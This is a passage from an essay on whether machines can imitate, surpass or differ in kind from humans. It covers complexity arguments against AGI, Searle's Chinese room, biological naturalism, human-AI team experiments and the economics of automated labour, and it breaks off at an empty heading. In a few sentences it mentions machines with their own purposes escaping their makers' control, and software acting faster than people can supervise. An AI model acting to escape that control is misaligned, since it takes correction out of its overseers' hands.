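The proof uses an artificial puzzle. The solver gets strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing at random. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that finding out which is true is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient way to learn human behaviour, she could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She could run her method several times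 and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best one did clearly better than guessing, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise it wouldn't. She would have solved an intractable puzzle efficiently, so she can't have such a method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found the flaw in the proof. A method that learns human behaviour needs to work only on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any labels that a computer can efficiently generate, including labels from a cryptographic code designed to look random. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

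To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the right labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that machines can't learn to sort photographs, which they have done well for more than a decade. It would even imply that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess almost always make legal moves, and people who speak mostly use words that exist. A learning method with the right built-in tendencies can exploit such structure, as the first networks to sort photographs well did. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that its particular structure makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is easy to learn.

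Children are also a problem for any such proof, because they learn to behave like the people around them from a small number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit most of what they need. That may be true, but then learning is feasible from the right starting point, and the proof doesn't show that engineers couldn't find one. Guerzhoy argues in a 2026 paper that if no efficient physical process could produce creatures that use language, then either their evolution on Earth was an extraordinary fluke, or the widely believed but unproven assumptions behind such proofs are false.

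Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to capture, even approximately, how people behave. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's experiment is some evidence against this. They asked an LLM to answer as each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had responded to a survey of 30 statements about whether science describes reality. On average, the LLM's answers differed from the real ones by only a few per cent. But averages can hide differences, and the imitations were noticeably more coherent in their views than the real people. This fits van Rooij and colleagues' expectation that stricter tests will reveal differences.

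### Imitating people and surpassing them

An argument that machines can't behave like people may not show that they can't outperform people. A machine that perfectly imitated an average chess player would lose to Magnus Carlsen. Turing pointed out in 1950 that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass for human, because its speed and accuracy would otherwise give it away. The table shows what would follow from each argument if it were sound.

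| Argument | What no machine could do | Would it rule out surpassing people? |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, speech | Answer sensibly whatever anyone says | Yes, in conversation |
| Descartes, action | Act well in every situation | Only by one machine in every domain |
| Lucas and Penrose | Recognise every mathematical truth that people can | Yes, in part of mathematics |
| Dreyfus | Cope with everyday life by rules alone, without a body | Yes, for machines of that kind |
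| Landgrebe and Smith, on coping | Handle new and changing situations as well as people do | Yes, in most of life |
| Landgrebe and Smith, on emulation | Reproduce a human mind | No, only imitation |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learn from examples to behave as people do | No, only imitation |

Van Rooij and colleagues would want to extend their result to abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that nobody could build a human-like mind piece by piece either, since an efficient way to make the pieces and put them together would be an efficient way to make the whole. But machines could surpass people in each domain without anyone putting the pieces together. Machines also don't have to learn from human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten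 Lee Sedol.

In some tasks, a machine succeeds only by imitating people. A program that stands in for voters in an opinion poll has to answer as they would, so a better-informed answer would be wrong. A limit on how well machines can imitate people would matter most in these tasks, but it would leave humans with a unique ability only if people didn't share the limit. To surpass people at predicting what someone will do, a machine has to be right more often than that person's friends, who are often wrong.

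## Could humans and machines differ in kind even if machines perform better?

Humans and machines could differ in kind even if machines did everything better, because what something is can matter regardless of how well it works. A perfect forgery of a ten-pound note buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. People who think no ability is beyond machines can still argue that machines don't understand or feel anything, aren't alive, or lack the standing to make certain decisions.

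### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding comes from the American philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't in the story, and Schank's program could make the same kind of inference.

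Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

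Searle's Chinese room thought experiment assumes the machine performs as well as a person, so it can't show that machines will perform worse. Searle distinguishes between having the causal powers of a brain and merely running a program, not between people and machines. He thinks the brain is itself a machine, and that anything with the same causal powers could think.

The most common reply is that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But something can be true of a part without being true of the whole, just as a man's heart can weigh 300 grams though the man doesn't. The system inside him might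 therefore understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle finds this absurd, because the part of the man that speaks English knows that the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. A defender of the reply would say that this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and that the dispute is about what the system knows.

Others would put Searle's room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's arms and legs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle answered that he would still only be following rules about symbols. He added that anyone who makes this reply concedes his point that understanding takes more than symbols. That is fair, but people who build robots can concede this without giving anything up.

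In another version, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. His intuition is least reliable here, because no single neuron in a real Chinese speaker understands Chinese either.

LLMs don't follow rules that someone wrote out by hand, as Schank's program did. But a person could in principle do an LLM's arithmetic with pencil and paper, so if Searle's Chinese room argument works at all, it applies to LLMs too. Whether it works depends largely on whether one shares the intuition that a room can't understand Chinese.

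### Does consciousness require a living body?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about whether it feels like anything to be that system. A bat probably has experiences and a stone probably doesn't. Turing made a similar distinction in 1950 when he wrote that people could ask whether machines think without first solving the mysteries of consciousness.

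Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough to produce consciousness. In a computation, only the order of the steps matters, so a program gives the same answer whether it takes a second or a year to run. Brains, however, depend on precise timing, as well as on electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Some bodily processes, such as digestion, require particular materials. Consciousness could too, in which case a computer could simulate it without being conscious.

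He favours biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim to have proved that a conscious machine is impossible, and he accepts that life doesn't have to be based on carbon. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on AI's current path but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

People who share his view often point out that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A reader's comment on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator does add. Nobody knows whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with addition, or only model it, as with a hurricane.

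Chalmers has a well-known argument that a machine could have conscious experience, just as it can do addition. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. She would behave as she always had, and Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience would fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. A biological naturalist can answer that no chip could do exactly the same job, because neurons also burn fuel, release chemicals and repair themselves. If the job includes all of that, a perfect replacement would have to be more or less a neuron.

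Some of Seth's critics sympathise with him. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable but says most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a more biological account of the mind but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on the theory that brains work mainly by prediction. *Diverse Intelligence*, a preprint that also replies to Seth, is more sceptical. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the surprising abilities of very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Kleiner's objection seems the most serious for anyone who wants a line between people and machines, because if engineers could give a machine the properties that matter, the line would separate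 people only from the machines that exist now.

### Something at stake

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a difference between organisms and machines that doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps taking in new matter and getting rid of the old. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a concern of its own, which is to stay alive.

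Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). Sugar is only a molecule, but it is food to a bacterium, which swims towards it. For Thompson, things mean something to a living being because it needs some of them and has to avoid others. He drew on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose word "autopoiesis", or self-production, describes how a cell makes the parts that keep it going. Bruiger (2018) applies this idea to AI in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, arguing that an organism mainly produces itself, whereas a machine produces something else that is useful to its makers.

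A company can switch off an LLM, keep its file for a year, and restart it exactly where it stopped, which nobody can do with a dog. But frozen human embryos have grown into healthy children after decades in storage, so the contrast has exceptions. A follower of Jonas could answer that an embryo pauses an activity that an LLM never performs.

Bruiger thinks the difference may not last. He finds it conceivable that a program will one day have purposes of its own, but warns that its makers would then lose control of it. The difference offers some reassurance, because a machine with nothing at stake has no reason of its own to take power from people, but competition between owners might still lead to machines replacing people, as in Butler's treatise. Making a machine more like a living thing would narrow the difference but could also make it more dangerous.

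Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, expects AI systems to become smarter, faster and better than people at almost everything, and probably self-aware as well. But he argues that only people are fit to lead, because only a being with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear or love, and nobody can fully grasp the consequences of their actions without such feelings. He compares AI systems to psychopaths, who can imitate sympathy well enough to win someone's trust and then exploit it without regret.

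Stewart's comparison with psychopaths undermines his argument. Psychopaths and trout both have central nervous systems, so having one does not make a creature fit to lead. Physical pain doesn't seem to be necessary for moral understanding, since people who are born unable to feel it can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others. Stewart also worries that a machine could drop its ethics in a single processing cycle, whereas evolution has built human ethics into our DNA. But people with ordinary DNA have organised massacres. Even if he is right about who should lead, unfit leaders have often taken power.

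### Is replacement a category error?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that humans differ from machines in that people hold each other to what they say. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a kind of commitment. A doctor who tells a patient that a mole is harmless has to give reasons if asked, and has to answer for it if she is wrong. An LLM can produce the same sentence without committing itself to anything. People decide whether the sentence is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and it has no standing until somebody accepts or rejects it.

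Fenoglio says that this is a difference of kind rather than degree, that no increase in ability will remove it, and that better models only make it easier to forget. He therefore thinks that people who expect machines to replace human intelligence are making a category error. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who made the term famous, gave the example of a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries in Oxford and then asks where the university is.

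No experiment could refute Fenoglio's view. In 2025, Jack Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in models and found that they could sometimes report such changes, though very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that no behavioural evidence could show that a machine has taken on a commitment, because commitment depends on the machine's position among people, not on what it can do. He says he deliberately designed the criterion this way.

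That means new benchmark results can't refute his claim, but also that we can't use the claim to predict them. Fenoglio could fully agree with someone who predicts only that machines will diagnose illnesses, prove theorems and run companies better than anyone alive. His argument is against the further claim that such machines would be thinkers and speakers in the way that we are.

His example of the car shows that a machine can displace something different in kind. He writes that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, and that cars took over much of the work of horses without copying their bodies. He says that such inventions gave people new possibilities without replacing the originals. But the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and only about 3 million by 1960.

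He also compares people to pilots, who he says don't become redundant as aircraft improve, because an aircraft without a pilot is a different kind of system. A pilotless aircraft may be a different kind of system, but it can still fly. Long-haul airliners used to carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, until better equipment made all three unnecessary.

The argument doesn't rule out a loss of power either. Fenoglio discusses the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and accepts that software can act faster than people can supervise it. He insists that people remained accountable because they had set the objective and the permissions. That seems right, but people can be accountable without being in control. They would keep their standing but lose their power if machines made every important decision and people took the blame.

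He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the standing they now lack. The law already gives a kind of standing to companies, which sign contracts and pay fines although they have no minds of their own. The precedent is imperfect because companies act through people, but it suggests that standing depends partly on what people choose to recognise.

### Decisions that machines ought not to make

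The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought people should refuse machines certain kinds of standing. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat several hundred patients an hour.

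In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people gain by living a human life. He recalled that the AI researcher John McCarthy had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He wrote that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but on a basis that no one should accept. He treated what computers ought to do as a moral question, separate from the technical question of what they can do.

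A defendant might disagree with Weizenbaum. If a program gave consistent sentences and a tired judge did not, someone who got an extra two years from the judge would have a serious complaint, and knowing that a human had made the mistake wouldn't help much. Weizenbaum's view is stronger where a decision also communicates something. A criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, which a program is poorly placed to express because it does not belong to the community.

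In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It treats human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, body and soul, and not as a set of skills. It says that equating this intelligence with an AI system's ability to perform tasks may lead people to value human beings for the work they can do, when an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else. It also says that only human beings are moral agents, and it repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

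Pope Leo XIV has continued this line of thought. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

Readers who don't believe in souls will need another reason to say that people and machines differ in kind. But they can accept the note's claim about dignity without such a reason, since most people already think a newborn matters as much as an adult, even though newborns can do almost nothing.

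### The case for continuity

Freud claimed that science had wounded human vanity three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people are animals, and Freud thought he had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. The historian Bruce Mazlish saw each step as ending a supposed break in nature. In a 1967 essay and later in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), he argued that the break between people and machines was disappearing too. People evolved along with their tools, he wrote, and the same scientific ideas explain how brains and machines work.

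Three earlier cases are weak evidence for a fourth, especially because Mazlish looked back at breaks that had already disappeared. Closing a break also doesn't remove the differences between the two sides. People descend from apes by small steps, for example, but a chimpanzee can't be held legally responsible for a crime.

Hayles, in *The end of being human*, calls the separation between people and technology an illusion. She defines cognition as sensing information, interpreting it, and acting in contexts that connect it with meaning. By this definition, bacteria, plants and clams have cognition, and computers are the first technology to have it. People and computers now form what she calls "cognitive assemblages". The term is useful for describing an office or a hospital, but her definition of cognition leaves out feeling. Seth could agree that a computer has cognition in this sense and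 still deny that it feels anything.

Klowden and Tao describe three responses to very capable machines and object to each. One is to judge work by technical standards alone, which they say gives no guidance on which questions to study or how to inspire students. Another is to welcome the replacement of human thought, but they warn that people could then lose the skill to monitor or even understand the machines they depend on.

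One way to maintain that humans and machines differ in kind is to give human intellect a permanent special status. Klowden and Tao think this could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The phrase originally described believers who found God in whatever science couldn't yet explain, so each discovery left less to attribute to God. Similarly, people might keep a list of things only humans can do and cross them off one by one as machines learn to do them. Klowden and Tao also notice a double standard. People are forgiven when they succeed by luck or rote memory, but when a machine does the same, critics treat it as proof that the machine is a mere parrot.

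The charge is fair against anyone who bases the difference between humans and machines on an ability. It doesn't work against Searle or Fenoglio, who grant the machine the ability at the start, or against *Antiqua et nova*, which doesn't base human dignity on ability. But if nothing a machine does could count against a difference, its defenders need some other reason to believe in it.

Believing that humans are special can also lead people to overestimate machines. Seth points out that people regard language as the mark of a human mind and know that they themselves are conscious. So when a machine uses language well, they tend to assume it is conscious too.

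Klowden and Tao prefer their Copernican view, which lets people care most about human intelligence, as they do about the Earth, without placing it at the centre. They add that another planet would matter just as much to its own inhabitants. The comparison helps explain people's attachment to human intelligence, but it assumes that human and machine intelligence are the same kind of thing. Astronomers showed by measurement that the Earth is a planet, whereas Klowden and Tao rely on similarities in what people and machines can do. Those similarities don't show whether a machine has a point of view from which anything could matter to it.

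### What would each difference settle?

Suppose a hospital's program reads scans better than any radiologist, but one day misses a tumour. The program has nothing to lose, so punishing it would be useless, and it can't take on a duty to the patient. If Jonas or Fenoglio is right about machines, responsibility stays with the hospital, the manufacturer and the staff, however good the program becomes. But they may not be able to exercise it. A radiologist who has to approve hundreds of the program's readings a day may be responsible for decisions she had no time to check.

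Moral status depends mainly on experience, so a mouse has a claim not to suffer, while a superhuman chess engine probably has no claims at all. Stewart concludes that erasing even a conscious AI system would not be immoral, but by "conscious" he means aware of itself and able to direct its own life. His conclusion follows only if the system also feels nothing, and Seth's critics doubt that anyone can be sure of that. Whether machines could be worthy successors to humanity also depends partly on whether they feel anything.

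None of these differences protects the price of human work. A client who wants a contract in French pays for the French text, whether or not the translator understands it. But work also matters to the person who does it, and a machine's effect on that person depends on how people use the machine. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, points out that a calculator saves an adult time without reducing her skill, but can stop a child from learning to add.

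Work that looks finished may also lack something the old way of doing it supplied. Klowden and Tao describe "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but give mathematicians little idea of why the result is true or where else the method might work. This is a gap in performance that a better machine might close by explaining the proof well, but mathematicians would still have to understand the explanation themselves.

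Whether a machine can hold a role depends on whether the role is mainly about results. A patient loses nothing if she learns that a program read her scan correctly. But a widow who learns that a program wrote her friend's letters of condolence may feel cheated, however kind the words, because she took the letters as a sign that her friend had been thinking of her. Many roles, such as teacher, therapist and judge, involve both results and something people value because a person does it. Machines may therefore surpass people at producing the results but be unable to do the rest, at least for as long as people care who does it. That attitude could change, as it did toward typewritten letters, which some people once found offensive.

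## Do people working with machines do better than machines alone?

People working with machines sometimes do better than machines alone, mostly at tasks where people are still better than the machine. Where the machine is better, adding a person has on average made the results worse, even though the person may do much better with the machine than without it. Using machines may therefore not be enough for people to keep pace with them.

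### An interim of 10 or 500 years

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers should depend on each other like a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He contrasted this with the automated systems of his day, in which the remaining people were "there more to help than to be helped" because they did only the jobs that nobody had managed to automate.

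In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experimenters' results into comparable figures, then saw what they showed in a few seconds. He concluded that computers should do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set goals, formed hypotheses, judged the results and dealt with very unlikely events. Licklider admitted that one man's record is weak evidence, but many researchers would recognise the pattern.

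Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would work together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Licklider figured that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

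### What a person adds to a chess engine

Chess has already gone through most of this interim. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, writes that the aim of this "Advanced Chess" was to reach the highest level of chess ever played. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics disappeared once both players had a machine to do it.

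In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with an ordinary laptop beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters because they were better at directing their machines' analysis. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Luck can play a large part in a single tournament, but the result suggests that in 2005 people could still improve on an engine's play, and that skill at chess wasn't the main thing they needed.

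Correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use engines, is the best place to look for a human contribution today. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by finding moves that engines missed. In 2017 he surprised the Russian correspondence champion with a twelfth move that seems at first to lose a piece and whose strength becomes clear only several moves later. Engines based on neural networks now find such moves. When he checked his favourite old games with these engines, almost all contained serious errors.

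Edwards thinks the main remaining hope for people may be very long plans. In one game of the championship, he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let either player claim a draw. He had to try something else, and the game was still drawn. Hans Berliner, an early champion, won the title with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won it with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

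*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins in the next final. All ten wins came because a former champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event, so nobody won a game by playing better chess. Ten players shared the title.

These draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because every player was a person using an engine. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, in which case even a player who improved slightly on the engine's moves would still draw. But a player who copied a good engine's moves would probably have drawn too. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* concludes that correspondence chess is no longer necessary, because engines already play each other without people.

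### What the experiments found

Chess is an unusually bad case for people because its rules are fixed and engines are very far ahead. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a broader range of tasks. It combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 and published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. This produced 370 comparisons, most of them about decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake.

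To compare such different tasks, they used a standard measure of effect size, Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is

(average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect size of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

In these experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

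The average hides a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
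| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 73 per cent. People working with the AI scored 69 per cent, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected the AI's mistakes, for a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the machine. In the bird task, people knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

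To improve on the AI's answers, a person has to know which reviews it got wrong. Getting some of those right isn't enough, since each review was either genuine or fake and a coin flip would get about half of them right.

The type of task mattered too. In decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better partner alone. In creative tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, it scored 0.19 higher. That gain came from only 34 comparisons and could easily have been zero, though it is often quoted as evidence that people and AI do well together at creative work. There is stronger evidence that the combination did better in creative tasks than in decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that a person can leave to the machine.

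### Has generative AI changed the result?

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce text or images). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis.

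Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The estimate of the shortfall also rests on just 171 of the effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, an experimenter can find that AI helps people but can't tell whether the combination does better than the AI alone.

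The later analysis found that combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show anything. But nobody assigned the studies at random to divide the work or not, so some other difference between them might explain the later result. The agents may also have misread papers, though Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The experiments also had to go through peer review, which takes time, so many of them probably tested models that companies have since replaced.

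*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which graders scored doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and doctors without it 74, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. But written cases leave out much of what a doctor does, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than she says she feels. In the researchers' next trial, which tested decisions about treatment rather than diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

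Research on forecasting often doesn't compare people working with machines to machines alone. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult an LLM made forecasts that were roughly a quarter more accurate than those of people with a weaker assistant. In software, the METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools also didn't test AI working alone. OpenAI's finding that its staff often have to correct agents' work that looks finished is better evidence that people still add something in software, since the agents' work would be worse without them.

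A better result also doesn't mean the person's own abilities have improved. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish tools that improve someone's abilities from tools such as calculators, which on the usual view do the task for them. The experiments measured people while they had access to the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their figures don't measure learning or lost skills.

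### When is it worth checking the machine's work?

As machines do more of the work, people increasingly contribute by checking it. Software can now check mathematical proofs, but Klowden and Tao explain that a person still has to notice when a machine has proved the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgets to specify that the numbers must be positive, a machine can use zero to produce a flawless proof that the theorem, as entered, is false.

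Checking takes time, though, which limits how much a person and a machine can produce together. If an agent writes 100 reports a day and a careful reader can check ten, the other 90 must either wait or go out unread.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things: the chance *p* that the work contains an error, the chance *d* that the reviewer catches it, the loss *L* if nobody does, and the cost *r* of the review. Reviewing pays when

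*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*

Suppose a human review costs £20 and catches half of all errors. If one report in 20 contains an error, reviewing pays when an error would cost more than £800. If the machine improves until only one report in 200 contains an error, that threshold rises to £8,000. People also tend to get worse at spotting errors as errors become rare, which raises the threshold further. So as machines improve, human review remains worthwhile only where mistakes are very expensive. Even there, a second machine might do the checking more cheaply.

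### If machines are better at everything, what is left to do?

Suppose that in the end people add nothing to what machines do at any task. It might seem that nobody would have a reason to employ them, but economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that this doesn't follow. What matters is comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker has to give up in order to do a job. Here is an invented example, in which a machine is better than a person at both of two jobs:

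| | Proofs per hour | Meals per hour | Proofs given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose a machine and a person have an hour to make five meals and write proofs. If the machine cooks, it finishes the meals in six minutes and writes 90 proofs in the other 54, while the person writes one, for a total of 91. If the person spends the hour cooking instead, the machine can write 100 proofs. They get the same five meals and nine more proofs, even though the machine cooks faster.

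Both the person and the machine's owner can gain from this trade. If the owner trades one proof for each meal, the person gets five proofs for an hour of cooking instead of making one, and the owner gives up five proofs instead of the ten the machine could make in the time it would take to cook those meals.

*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, mentions a version of this argument in which superhuman machines compare to people as people compare to ants. In that version, the machines' time would still be valuable, so they might find it useful to trade with us. But working with a weaker partner also takes time and effort. The cook saves the machine six minutes. If the machine needs seven minutes to explain the order and check that the food is safe, it would do better to do the cooking itself. Ants could do many jobs for us, such as cleaning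 inside pipes, but we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want. The experiments described above suggest that this burden is real for people and AI too.

### When machines are cheap to copy

The example also assumes that there is only one machine. If its owner can rent another, the person's hour is worth no more than the six minutes of machine time it replaces. If a machine costs £200 an hour, that is £20. If copying brings the price down to £20 an hour, it is £2. If she needs to earn £8 an hour to pay for food and rent, she can't live on her wage once machines cost less than £80 an hour. Cooking is still her comparative advantage and her best job, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage she can live on.

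Her living costs might fall as well. When machines cost £20 an hour, they cook a meal for 40 pence, so the £2 she earns in an hour pays for the cooking of five meals, as many as she could cook herself in that time. If cooking were all she had to buy, she would be no poorer than before. But she also has to pay for ingredients, which take land to produce, and for somewhere to live. Her rent may rise while her wage falls if the owners of the machines want the same land and electricity for data centres.

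### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo applies this logic to a whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He uses AGI to mean that computers can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power.

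He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which he suggests could include the arts and hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth elsewhere.

Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If cooking were essential and only people did it, the number of meals would stay fixed while machines produced ever more mathematical proofs. Eventually the economy would gain more from another meal than from another thousand proofs, so machines would start to cook. People could keep cooking alongside them.

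From then on, a person's wage is the price of the computing power that their work saves. That is the six minutes of machine time again. If all work is of the bottleneck type, total output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is all human work, measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and *A* is what a unit of computing power produces.

The most important assumption is whether machines and labour are added or multiplied. In many standard models of today's economy, they multiply each other, so better equipment makes each worker more valuable. In this sense, people and their tools have advanced together. Once the two are added instead, another data centre does not make a cook's hour more valuable.

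Workers' share of income is then *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 10, the share is half. If *Q* then grows to 990, it falls to 1 per cent, although no worker earns less. As computing power grows, the share approaches zero. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this. People may keep those jobs, but only by doing them for less than a machine would cost.

Workers may still be better off. Restrepo argues that their total wages can't fall below what they would earn in an economy without AI, because a group of workers could always produce things the old way. But some workers could lose badly. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, wages for a particular skill can drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that people with that skill could still do.

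### Objections to the model

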